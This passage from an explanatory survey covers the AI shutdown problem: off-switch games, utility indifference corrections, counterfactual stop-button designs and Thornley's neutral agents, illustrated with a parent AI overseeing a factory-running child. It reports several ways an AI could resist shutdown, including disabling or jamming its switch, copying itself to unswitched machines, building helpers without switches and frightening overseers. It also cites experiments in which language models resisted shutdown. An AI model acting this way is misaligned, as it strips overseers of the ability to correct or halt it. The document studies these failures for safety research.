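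If a child is certain what its action is worth, it has reason to wait for its parent only if the parent never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for several models of an imperfect human, including some in which outcomes have more than one kind of value. In all of them, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

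Not every uncertain agent wants more information. The rule that free information never hurts applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the standard rules of probability. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an AI might not be like this and so might not value learning. Even an AI that does value learning might not learn what people actually prefer. A child that can read its parent's goal in the parent's code is less likely to have this second problem, but it still might not value learning.

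Since the parent writes the child's beliefs, it might be tempted to make the child more doubtful than the evidence warrants. In the running example, the child acts without asking if it estimates the chance of a flaw at below about 1.2%, waits for the parent if its estimate is between 1.2% and about 49%, and stops if its estimate is higher. If the parent instills too much doubt, the child never starts the factory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in simulations, where the robot is most valuable to its user when its uncertainty is accurate. Excessive doubt does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a child running a whole factory would.

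Waiting protects the parent only if the child also does what it announced. Nalisnick's lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, list this among the assumptions that may be hard to enforce. A child could announce a harmless production schedule, get permission, and run a different one.

### A child that has learned enough to disagree

The calculation changes if the child has evidence about itself that the parent lacks. Let p be the child's estimate of the chance of a flaw, based on its own evidence before any press. After a press, it should go on if (1 − p) × 0.05 × 10 is greater than p × 0.8 × 50, which holds when p is below about 1.2%. For example, a child that starts at 0.5% will put the chance of a flaw at about 7% after a press, and going on still has an expected value of about 5.5.

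To lower its estimated chance of being flawed from one in ten to 1.2%, the child needs evidence that is about nine times as likely if the child is sound as if it is flawed. A few months of good output might provide this. The arithmetic assumes that the parent's alarm and the child's evidence are independent once we know whether the child is flawed. If the parent has already seen the good output and presses anyway, the press should count as stronger evidence of a flaw.

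This is a simple case of the situation in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, where an AI thinks one of three goals is the true one and that its programmers know which. It starts to pursue the first goal, sees the programmers walk towards the shutdown button, and concludes that this goal is wrong. It considers the other two equally likely. It could pursue a compromise between them, or shut down and let the programmers pursue the right one. If no compromise serves both goals well, shutting down looks better, even if the programmers are less capable than the AI.

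However, the AI could also avoid the shutdown, learn which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. An AI that foresees this may resist now so that it is still running later. The factory program has the same option. After a press, halting is worth 0 and carrying on is worth −28.4. But if the program could block the halt, test itself perfectly before it did any damage, and carry on only if it passed, that would be worth 0.36 × 10 = 3.6. If the parent could run the same test on the halted program and restart it if it passed, the parent would get the 3.6 that way, and the program would have no reason to block the halt. A switch that the parent can reverse therefore removes some of the incentive to resist.

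Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged the gap in their conclusion. In their game, the human's press of the switch is the only source of information about the objective. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, learn from those, and then decide. This is easier in one respect when the parent is an AI, because its alarm is a program, while people's values are hard to read off their brains. A child with a copy of the alarm would know when to expect a press, so it would learn nothing from receiving one.

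Arbital argues that making the child believe it can't learn any more would undermine its reason to defer. The child defers because it thinks that what the programmers do depends on which goal is right, so it can learn from watching them. If it believes that nothing it could observe would help it tell which goal is right, it will average over the possible goals and pursue the average as it would a goal it was certain of.

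People disagree about how serious the problem is. A forum post, *Updated deference is not a strong argument*, argues that it isn't a strong objection to building AIs that are uncertain about their goals, though the post accepts that the approach may have other, unresolvable difficulties. A commenter on the post thinks the point of the objection is that uncertainty alone doesn't keep an AI corrigible after it has seen all the evidence. Someone still has to write a learning procedure that ends at the right answer, and many researchers wanted corrigibility because they doubt that anyone can.

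A well-informed child that ignores a mistaken press helps the parent. If every sound child did so and every flawed child still obeyed, the parent would avoid the 0.45 that it loses to mistaken presses. But some flawed children will also be sure of themselves, and the parent loses 50 for each flawed child that carries on after a press. Permission to disobey therefore benefits the parent only if fewer than about 11% of the flawed children that it tries to halt use that permission. A parent that can't tell justified from unjustified confidence would do better to insist on obedience.

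Ideally, according to Arbital, an AI would believe that its reasoning about its own goal will be wrong even after it has allowed for that possibility, with shutting down as the one exception. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle. You must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told you that whichever city you choose will be the wrong one. Theories of rational choice differ on what to do, and Arbital does not claim that any of them gives reasoning an AI could use.

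### When each side sees only part of the picture

A child with good evidence that it is sound could show the evidence to its parent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the two sides can't share everything they know. The human and the AI still have a common goal, and the human still reasons without error, but each side sees only part of the situation.

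In the paper's main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her AI assistant has code for the job, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
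| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for 2.0. The user then knows that any code she is asked about is for 2.0, so she refuses only when it would crash her computer. This is the best available plan, worth 1.75.

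So an AI that shares its overseer's goal completely can still have reason to bypass the switch. If parent and child were in this position, the parent would choose a child that sometimes acted without asking. The agreement result above does not cover this case, because it assumes the two have the same information.

Garber and colleagues also show that an AI can always wait for the human's decision without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything the human knows. The second result is a problem for a parent, because a factory program that reads the parent's monitoring data as well as its own sensors knows everything the parent knows. If the two really share a goal, the switch then adds nothing to their best joint plan.

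In the cases in between, the AI can wait less often when the human knows more or when the AI knows less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best plan has the assistant wait with one kind of code and run the other without asking. The extra information raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3.

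Communication has similarly uneven effects. If the AI can report everything it sees, it can always defer to the human. But if the channel is limited, letting the AI send one more message can make it go from always deferring to almost never deferring. A parent that wants a child to defer should therefore ask for full reports, and shouldn't assume that slightly fuller ones will help.

All this assumes that the human draws conclusions from the fact that the AI asked her. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores that fact and decides only on what she observes herself. Giving her more information can then lower the payoff, so an AI that shared her goal could have reason to withhold information from her. An AI parent might well decide by a similar fixed rule, such as using the override whenever a certain reading is too high.

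The results apply to a single round in which waiting does not reduce the payoff, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoffs may omit things the human cares about. In that case, a designer may reasonably accept a lower payoff in exchange for an AI that defers more often.

### When the flaw is in the child's judgement

The discussion so far assumes that the child reasons correctly even when it is flawed. That assumption fits a program with a faulty sensor, which can still understand what a press means. But the flaw may lie in the goals or beliefs that the child uses to decide whether to obey.

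One of the cases in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can lead an AI to ignore a person's recommendation. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, an AI tries to serve a person's goal and learns about it from what she does. In Carey's example, a risky action gives the person either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one gives her 1. She knows which result the risky action will have and recommends an action. The AI is supposed to learn from her recommendation, but in one case in ten a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI counts the −50 as 54. An AI with this error expects at least 2 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. As a result, she loses 50 in 5% of cases. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which outweighs anything she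 can gain in the rest.

Adding a shutdown order makes no difference, because the faulty AI evaluates the order with the same faulty goal and ignores it. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to halt when told, the person can recommend the safe action and order a halt if the AI does anything else. In nine cases out of ten she then scores 1, and in the other she scores 0, for an average of 0.9.

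This works only while the AI has no way around the switch. If the faulty AI can take a route on which no one can order it to halt, it does, and the loss returns. Carey also tries rewarding the AI for halting. With a large reward, it halts even when nothing is wrong, so the person gets nothing. If the reward equals what the AI would have expected from carrying on, the AI leaves the switch alone when avoiding it would leave the AI slightly worse off. But it avoids the switch if it can gain even slightly by doing so, for example by putting the switch's hardware to another use.

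In the running example, a flawed child would make the same error if it counted the damage it does as a gain of 50. Before a press, it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 from running. After a press, it correctly puts the chance of a flaw at 64% and expects 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 50 = 35.6, so the parent's warning gives it more reason to keep running. An error in the child's beliefs can be just as harmful. A child with the right goal will also ignore the press if it wrongly thinks its parent halts half of all sound children, as the table of parents showed.

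The proof that parent and child gain together still holds, but these children don't meet its conditions. *The Veto Variable* likewise limits the off-switch result to an agent with well-founded doubts about its objective and a correct model of the people it learns from. A switch that only sound children obey loses the parent 0.65, as before, but it would be worth having again if more than about 16% of flawed children could still judge a press correctly. A parent that expects mostly broken sensors and bad schedules can therefore get some use from a child that obeys out of good judgement, but relying on that judgement is least safe when the child's goals are in doubt.

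The child could check whether its own model is wrong, but the check can miss errors. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that an AI should obey at first and test whether its model predicts the person's orders. If the predictions are poor, the AI keeps obeying permanently. Carey describes an AI that can't tell a particular good action from a bad one and treats them as the same. When the person chooses the good action every time, the AI concludes that its model is perfect, and from then on it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, this AI will ignore every later order to halt.

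Carey accepts that the theorems apply if the designers have made no mistakes in the AI's goals or beliefs. But an AI can't reason about every possible world and every possible goal, so its designers have to use many shortcuts, any of which can contain an error. People want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, and Carey calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

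Tests on language models suggest that obedience can depend on details such as where an instruction appears. In the experiments with maths problems described earlier, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

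Carey's remedy is a small, simple module that detects the order to halt and overrides whatever the rest of the system has decided. Someone could check this module rigorously even if the whole system is too complicated to check. This should appeal to an AI parent, which can't predict everything a more capable child will do but may be able to verify a few hundred lines of its code.

The module alone would not be enough. Carey also wants the AI to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the AI's goals and beliefs are wrong in many other ways. Otherwise a child that can't disobey the module could still copy itself to a machine without one. The parent therefore has to shape the child's goals as well, though it may need to get only this part of them right. It might compensate the child for being halted, or build a child that has no preference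 between a longer run and a shorter one. In either case, the child doesn't have to judge whether halting it was wise.

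## Compensating the child so that it has no stake in the switch

A child that loses nothing by being halted has no reason to resist the killswitch. A designer can try to achieve this by making the parent's press of the switch add as much to the child's score as stopping takes away. Researchers call this method *utility indifference*.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that minds being blown up would first take control of the explosives or the person. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it could skip that step, which would only add another way for its plan to fail. The AI might still turn on people, but the detonator would probably work if it did.

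### The correction

Soares and colleagues, one of whom was Armstrong, give the agent two goals. Call the factory program's normal goal N, and the goal that takes over after a press S, for shutdown. The program's score is then

- N, if the parent does not press
- S + (expected N without a press − expected S after a press), if the parent presses

The part in brackets is the correction. Its first term gives the child what it would have achieved by running, so the child has no reason to prevent a press. Its second term subtracts what the child expects to gain from the shutdown goal, so it has no reason to cause one.

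Suppose the child expects a score of 10 from running and 0 from halting under the shutdown goal. If the parent presses the switch, a correction of 10 is added to the child's score, so the child expects 10 either way. If a clean halt scored 3, the correction would be 7 and the total would still be 10. The child still has reason to halt properly, because the correction is fixed before it acts. If it botched the halt and scored 1 instead of 3, the correction would still be 7 and its total would be only 8.

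Without a correction, a sound child lost 0.5 because of the switch, and a flawed one lost 8. The correction is meant to reduce both losses to zero by compensating each child according to its own goal.

A fixed credit would not work. Suppose the child expects 10 if it is not halted, the parent halts a sound child one time in twenty, and the child would lose 0.1 by dodging the switch. The child would dodge if the credit were below 8, and it would gain from getting itself halted if the credit were above 10. The smaller the loss from dodging, the narrower the safe range, and a large order or a broken machine would move the range. The credit therefore has to follow what the child expects.

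The method also works for a full override. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot adds up its rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Its reward then averages 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it does the first job properly. A correction to its reward when it changes jobs cancels the gain from the extra wristbands, so it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

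### What the parent has to know

To use Armstrong's method, a designer must be able to access and change the AI's goal, but need not understand it. A parent AI can do this if it writes the child's goal as explicit code. If it trains the child by trial and error instead, there may be no such code to change, and the parent is then no better placed than a human designer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that programmers cannot set real AIs' goals as they please, and defends the simple model as a first exercise.

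Someone also has to calculate the correction, and Armstrong's method is to sort possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to the event that halts the AI. He thinks people are unlikely to manage this. The AI would be much better at it, in his view, but leaving it to the AI could be dangerous. An AI parent could do some of the sorting itself, at least for a child no more capable than it is. It could start with coarse groups, since Armstrong proves that refining them later doesn't make the earlier calculations wrong. The parent could also use the groups to check the correction. In each group, the child should expect the same score whether or not it is halted, so a parent that can read both expected scores in the child's memory would notice if they began to differ.

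An AI parent is worse placed in another respect. Armstrong recommends making the AI indifferent to an event whose probability stays constant, such as a quantum measurement. If the AI works out the outcome in advance, the formula may require the value of an impossible world, which means dividing zero by zero. An alarm program triggers the parent's press of the switch, and a child with a copy of that program might predict the press with certainty. The parent could add a random device that blocks the alarm's command to the switch one time in a million. The parent would then compensate the child for what the device does, regardless of the alarm.

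The parent could instead make the child certain that the switch will never be pressed. *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum discussion, advises against this. The child would still prefer not to be halted, so it would have reason to correct its beliefs if it discovered the tampering. Changing the child's goal leaves its beliefs accurate.

### Pressing the switch after bad luck

"Expected N without a press" can mean two things. In the 2015 formula, the child averages over all the cases in which no press occurs, which we call the *conditional* correction. The *causal* correction starts from the child's situation at the moment of the press and estimates what it would have achieved from there if something outside had blocked the press. Armstrong's 2010 formula is causal because it compares only worlds with the same history.

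The conditional and causal corrections differ when button presses tend to accompany bad news. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average score over unpressed cases is 10, and the conditional correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. Its expected score doubles, although the coin is as likely to land tails as before. The causal correction gives the agent what it would have got after tails without the press, which is 0, so the arm is useless.

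A factory program waiting to hear about a large contract could do the same by arranging to be halted if the contract falls through. If it can't reach the switch, it might commit itself to wrecking a machine when the contract is lost, so that the parent presses the switch. The trick works however unlikely the good outcome is, and is nicknamed the "infinite improbability drive". In the discussion of *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, one participant believes that the causal correction also allows the trick, and another replies that only the conditional correction does, which the coin example supports.

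The conditional correction also gives the child a reason to remove anything that would halt it after good news. This matters most for a flawed child, which may see what alarms its parent as good news. The table applies both corrections to two children from the running example, one that values the damage from a flaw as the parent does and one with a sign error. Each child knows how often the parent presses, and halting is worth 0.

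| Value the child puts on the damage | Switch disabled | Switch kept, conditional correction | Switch kept, causal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 8.6 | 4 |
| +50 | 14 | 10.9 | 14 |

With the conditional correction, the child with the sign error gains 3.1 by disabling the switch, so the method fails for the child that most needs halting. The causal correction removes this incentive, but it also removes the other child's reason to protect the switch, which was worth 3.55 to that child when it obeyed out of good judgement.

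Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from pressing its own button after bad luck, and left this to later work. They thought it would be harder to get the agent to consider what happens after a press.

### What a compensated child neglects

A child with either correction plans as if the parent will never press the switch. Even if it can predict exactly how likely a press is, it no longer gains anything by preparing for one. Until the parent presses the switch, the correction doesn't reduce the child's output, because the child pursues its normal goal at full strength.

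The child therefore has no reason to maintain the switch for its own sake. If the line to the parent frays and repairing it would leave the child 0.01 worse off, the child won't repair it. *Learning values versus indifference* makes the general point that an indifferent AI has no incentive to manipulate the process by which people change its goal, but also none to preserve it. An AI that is uncertain about its goal has both incentives. The post describes an attempt to combine the two approaches so that only the incentive to preserve the process remains, but the attempt failed.

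A parent can make up for some of this neglect by inspecting the line itself. If one switch in ten had failed by the time the parent needed it, the gain from having switches would fall from 3.35 to about 3.0, so inspection would be worth up to about 0.36 per child.

It is harder for the parent to keep track of helpers that the child builds. Suppose the child writes a program to run the furnaces, and connecting it to the killswitch would cost 0.01. If the parent halts the child and the furnaces carry on, the shutdown goal counts this as −50. The correction cancels that penalty completely:

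| Furnace program | Normal goal, no press | Shutdown goal, after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Not connected | 10 | −50 | 60 | 10 |

The child does better by 0.01 if it leaves the furnaces unconnected, and would make the same choice if the penalty were a million. Soares and colleagues prove this for any saving, however small, and any penalty, however large. They note that a version Armstrong was about to publish avoids this failure but still leads the agent to act as if it had false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles. That version appeared in *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015), which adapts his 2010 idea to agents that change their goals more generally.

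Compensation might lead the child to accept a bad gamble. Suppose a trader will pay the child 1 if it is still running at the end of the month, and the child must pay the trader 1,000 if the parent has halted it. The parent halts one child in eight, so the bet loses about 124 on average. The child accepts because, if halted, it would receive the same credit as if it had won, and the parent would owe the 1,000.

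The parent could forbid such contracts, but it is harder to forbid every plan that goes wrong only if the child is halted. A child that won't spend anything to influence whether the switch is pressed also won't buy a valve that lets the furnaces cool safely if the child is halted. This undermines the caution condition described earlier, because halting such a child may do more harm than leaving it running. The child also takes no care to avoid pressing the switch by accident. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, another forum post, notes that if someone leaves such an AI's button on the floor, the AI "won't avoid standing on it".

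The correction itself isn't secure, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the second goal, so that the agent keeps a small stake in it. Leaving 1% would also be enough to get the furnaces connected. After a press, the child would lose 0.5 if the furnaces were unconnected. Since one child in eight is halted, its average loss would be about 0.06, more than the 0.01 it would lose by connecting them. But the child would then care about presses again, because if the furnaces were already running unconnected, it would lose 0.5 by being halted and would have a slight reason to resist.

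### Scoring the child in two imagined cases

*Stop button: towards a causal solution*, a forum post, tries to give the AI a positive reason to keep its switch working. It scores each plan twice, once supposing that someone tries to press the button and once supposing that nobody does. The score is

(whether the AI halts, supposing someone tries to press) + (how well it meets its normal goal, supposing nobody tries)

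Suppose halting on command counts for 1 and a normal run of the factory counts for 10. A child with a working switch scores 11. Disabling the switch lowers its score to 10, because it can no longer halt on command. Pressing the switch itself lowers its score to 1, because the factory doesn't run. The child also has no reason to manipulate the parent, because both parts of the score take the parent's wishes as given.

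Unlike a compensated child, this one would repair a frayed line. It might go too far, since according to the post such an AI would probably build an elaborate system to detect whether anyone wants to press the button. It would also try to keep people alive so that they could still press it. If its parent is an AI, the child might therefore resist people who want to shut the parent down.

According to the post itself, the design fails when the AI delegates work. A child with unconnected furnaces still halts on command, so it scores 11, compared with 10.99 when the furnaces are connected. One of the post's scenarios is an AI that stops when told while its drones go on to kill everyone, and this outcome scores highly in both cases.

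The method requires a model of the world in which the designer can set a person's wish to press the switch without changing anything else. The post gives no exact way to build one, but suggests separate models for people and for physics. This is easier for an AI parent, because its wish to press the switch is the output of an alarm program that it can turn on or off in a simulation.

A commenter on *Stop button* asks why an AI trained on such imagined cases would respect a real press that its own behaviour had provoked. The commenter suggests that it might care only about cases in which an outside force made people want to press the button, and might barricade the button against people who were merely alarmed. The post's author replies that the training would include cases in which the AI has already done something alarming, and that imagining something already true changes nothing.

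The commenter replies that people's wishes never respond to the AI's actions during training, but do in reality. A capable AI would notice the difference, and then nobody could rely on what it had learned. It might also frighten people to find out whether it was still in training. The objection applies equally to a parent that trains its child with the alarm fixed on or off, since the real alarm responds to what the child does.

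The commenter eventually accepts that an AI sees no benefit in deceiving people about their wish to halt it if it assumes it cannot affect that wish. But someone could take the AI's money by betting that people will want to halt it as soon as it behaves alarmingly. The author suggests that a $100,000 bet might even lead the AI to do something very unsafe, because it would not expect a shutdown to follow. A later post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, extends the idea beyond a single button by rewarding the AI for letting people's wishes determine outcomes.

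The three designs fail in different ways:

| Failure | Conditional correction | Causal correction | *Stop button* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by being halted after bad luck | Yes | No | No |
| Neglects the switch | Yes, unless presses screen out bad luck | Yes | No |
| Builds helpers without switches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes bets that lose if it is halted | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The dispute over whether the problem is hard

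MIRI's researchers treat the shutdown problem as unsolved. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes workshops at which they put it to mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody had a really good idea. The proposed fixes kept failing, and some turned out to be equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody could ever press the button. Such an AI would scare its user into pressing the button after every setback. Setbacks would then happen only when the button was pressed, which the AI believes can't happen, so it would believe that setbacks can't happen either. The agent with the coin and the arm fails in the same way.

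They conclude that it is hard to damage an AI's ability to steer towards its goals in just one place, much as it is hard to give it a single false probability without affecting the rest. They expect the difficulties in these simple models to reappear in real systems, with further complications. They accept that far less work has gone into the problem than into string theory, so the workshops don't show that no solution exists. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints the account, says that an earlier draft gave the intuitions from this work as the real reason MIRI is so confident that the problem is hard.

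A commenter independently proposed a solution that closely resembles Armstrong's, with a known change to prevent the AI from managing the news. In the commenter's version, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device calculates how long each journey would take from where Bob is and adjusts his pay to make up the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. Bob never has a reason to interfere with the button, even if traffic has delayed him, because the calculation includes the delay.

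The commenter believes this fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals, and wonders why MIRI presents the problem as open. Koen Holtman, who has also worked on such designs, similarly says the 2015 paper tried and failed to meet its own criteria, and that Armstrong's 2017 paper with O'Rourke contains a correct design.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. MIRI also wanted the AI to keep its button and pass it on to any AI it built, which Bob would not do if doing so took any time. The commenter points out that Bob wouldn't give up even a second to take a route that passed near both destinations. The causal correction solves the problem of switching goals if the designer can write the goals explicitly and calculate the compensation correctly. It doesn't solve the larger problem of designing goals that are both useful and corrigible, and *Corrigibility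 Transformation* found in 2025 that researchers had made little progress on this since 2015.

Thorstad thinks the case that shutdown would be difficult is unproven. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. What the dog wants can depend on whether he has asked, just as the factory program's two goals depend on the parent's press. MIRI worries about an agent that can plan ahead and so has reason to influence whether the request ever comes. The causal correction removes that reason, but only by making the child not care what happens after a press.

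## Children that do not rank all outcomes on one scale

Compensation keeps the child's outcomes on a single scale and adjusts the scores until pressing the switch makes no difference. A parent could instead build a child that doesn't use a single scale. The main argument for this comes from Thornley, who proved three theorems about when an agent will interfere with its own switch. A parent can be sure that a child will leave its switch alone only if the child violates at least one of the theorems' conditions.

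### When an agent interferes with its switch

Suppose the factory program can leave the switch alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. By Thornley's first theorem, an agent that would rather keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that would rather halt will reliably try to cause it.

The conditions look mild. The agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of a better outcome. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C, and adding an option D must not change these preferences. It must be indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it ranks equally. It must also find two courses of events equally good if they differ only in whether it tried to tamper.

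This result does not apply to an agent with no preference between running and halting. But Thornley's second theorem shows that such cases are rare if the agent's preferences are *complete*. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, and if it is indifferent, the smallest improvement to either option makes it prefer that option.

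Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It can discover zero to five facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and for a given shutdown time it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between four facts with an early shutdown and three with a late one. Then it must prefer five facts early to three late, and four early to two late. It can be indifferent between each early outcome and at most one late outcome, so it lacks a preference in at most six of the 36 early-late pairs. In at least 30 pairs, it has a reason to interfere with the switch.

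It might still leave the switch alone if interfering meant giving up too much. Thornley's third theorem, which also assumes complete preferences, shows that a more patient agent will give up more to interfere. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and places no value on an extra day without discoveries. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101. Building an impatient child to avoid this would also make the child less useful, since a program that runs a factory has to buy steel before it can sell machines.

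Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the information an agent gets from a request to shut down, and that this information may be enough to make the agent prefer shutting down. An agent that cares about people's requests will also mind having defied one, which violates the condition about tampering.

The running example supports Thorstad's reply when the child has sound judgement. That child prefers to halt after the switch is pressed, so the theorem, which still holds, predicts that it will cooperate. But the child with the sign error prefers to go on, so the theorem predicts that it will resist. Thorstad's reply is therefore least useful for children with faults like this one, which are the children that most need a switch.

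Thornley doubts that training the child to dislike tampering would give the parent any real assurance. The child might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, and later build a decoy switch or recruit another program to block the real switch. The dislike might also be too weak to deter the child when it meets an opportunity much larger than any in training. A parent that writes the child's goal as code can set the strength of the dislike directly, but it still has to define tampering.

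The remaining condition is completeness, which the first theorem doesn't assume. But the theorem applies only where the agent prefers one state of the switch to the other. A child with incomplete preferences could lack such a preference in every case and still care how well it does its work.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where a *history* is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. Such a child prefers a month in which it makes ten machines to a month in which it makes nine, but has no preference between one month with ten machines and two months with nine, or with a thousand. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests this proposal.

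This lack of preference is a *preferential gap*, which differs from indifference because it can remain after one of the options improves. People's gaps are smaller than this child's, which no number of machines would close. Someone who can't choose between a job in Paris and one in Rome may still be unable to choose after the Rome job adds a day's holiday, but a large enough pay rise would settle the matter.

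Suppose the parent will probably halt the factory program after one month. The program could use some of its resources to jam the switch, which would probably let it run for a second month. The table shows the program's total output in each case, with the probability in brackets.

| Plan | Halts after one month | Halts after two months | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 (90%) | 10 (10%) | 5.5 |
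| Jam the switch | 4 (10%) | 9 (90%) | 8.5 |

An ordinary maximiser jams the switch, because 8.5 is more than 5.5. The child with gaps compares the plans one column at a time. Whether it halts after one month or two, it does better if it has left the switch alone. Jamming's only advantage is a better chance of a longer history, which the child doesn't value, so it leaves the switch alone.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* calls this property *neutrality*. A neutral agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between histories of different lengths. To get from the gaps to neutrality, we must also assume that an agent won't give up anything to change the odds between things it has no preference among. For example, a shopper who is happy with any flavour of ice cream won't bribe the person who draws the flavour at random. Each of the child's plans is like a random draw between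 lengths, and jamming is like bribing the person who draws.

In this work, an agent prefers A to B if it reliably chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A child that had to choose between certainly halting today and certainly halting next month would choose at random, and half the time it would resist. The proposal relies on the fact that a competent agent never faces such a choice, because any real plan leaves some chance of halting today and some chance of halting next month. The child can therefore compare the plans length by length, as in the table. This means a parent must never make the child certain of when it will halt.

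Neutrality also does not settle some cases. If jamming used no resources, both plans would give the same output in each column, and the child would have no reason to refuse to jam. Almost any real attempt uses time or computing power, but the parent should make sure that tampering always uses some resources. The child might also disable the switch by accident, for instance by building a warehouse over the cable because that is the cheapest site. Putting several switches in different places would make this unlikely.

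The child might also treat a successful attempt as evidence of its own power. Suppose it reasons that if it jams the switch and is still running in the second month, it must be clever enough to make 12 machines by then. Jamming now gives 4 machines rather than 5 in the first column, but 12 rather than 10 in the second, so neutrality doesn't settle whether to jam the switch. One reply is that succeeding with a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power than succeeding with a serious one, so the child would choose the feeble attempt, which would probably fail.

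### Trading with a neutral child

An agent with incomplete preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the factory program expects to run for one month and make five machines. A trader offers to swap this for two months and five machines, and the program, which has no preference between the two, may accept. The trader then offers to swap that for one month and four machines, and the program may accept again for the same reason, leaving it with one machine fewer than it started with and nothing in return. If it accepts each offer half the time, the trader succeeds in one attempt out of four.

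The child can protect itself by making a plan and keeping to it. It remembers that it could have had one month and five machines, and refuses any swap that leaves it with a worse history of the same length. Some philosophers consider this irrational because they think what an agent prefers now shouldn't depend on what it turned down earlier. A parent needn't care if the rule works. The rule also matters for the switch, because a child that kept losing to traders would have a reason to rewrite its preferences to make them complete. But the protection depends on the child's memory, so a parent that resets the child or restores it from a backup should also restore its record of past offers.

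A neutral child is less vulnerable than a compensated one to the earlier bet, which wins it 1 if the parent doesn't halt it and loses it 1,000 if the parent does, because it still counts the loss in histories where it halts early. Under a fuller version of the rule, it weighs histories of different lengths as if it could not affect how likely each length is, so it refuses the bet if the probability of an early halt, on that assumption, is above about 0.1%.

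Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their work. In his example, an agent on a small grid with two coins has two moves before it shuts down, but can press a button for three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would still press it only half the time if the extra moves led to a thousand coins. He compares its reasoning to that of someone who doesn't pay tax because they will be richer that way whether or not they go to jail, which ignores how paying affects their chance of going to jail.

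The loss is smaller if someone else can extend the run. A parent that wants the factory to finish a large order can leave the child running for another week, so the child doesn't need to want the extra week. But the parent has to provide everything that keeps the child running. A neutral child has no reason of its own to pay for a smoke alarm, even if a fire in the server room would end its run.

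### Training neutral agents

A training method for these gaps exists. Thornley and colleagues first tried it on very simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, and Cullen and colleagues have since used it on larger neural networks and on language models. The agent goes through the same situation many times, 32 in the newer experiments, and gets less reward each time it picks a length it has picked before. Because it can't remember earlier rounds, it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. It does best by choosing a length at random and then doing the best work it can within that length.

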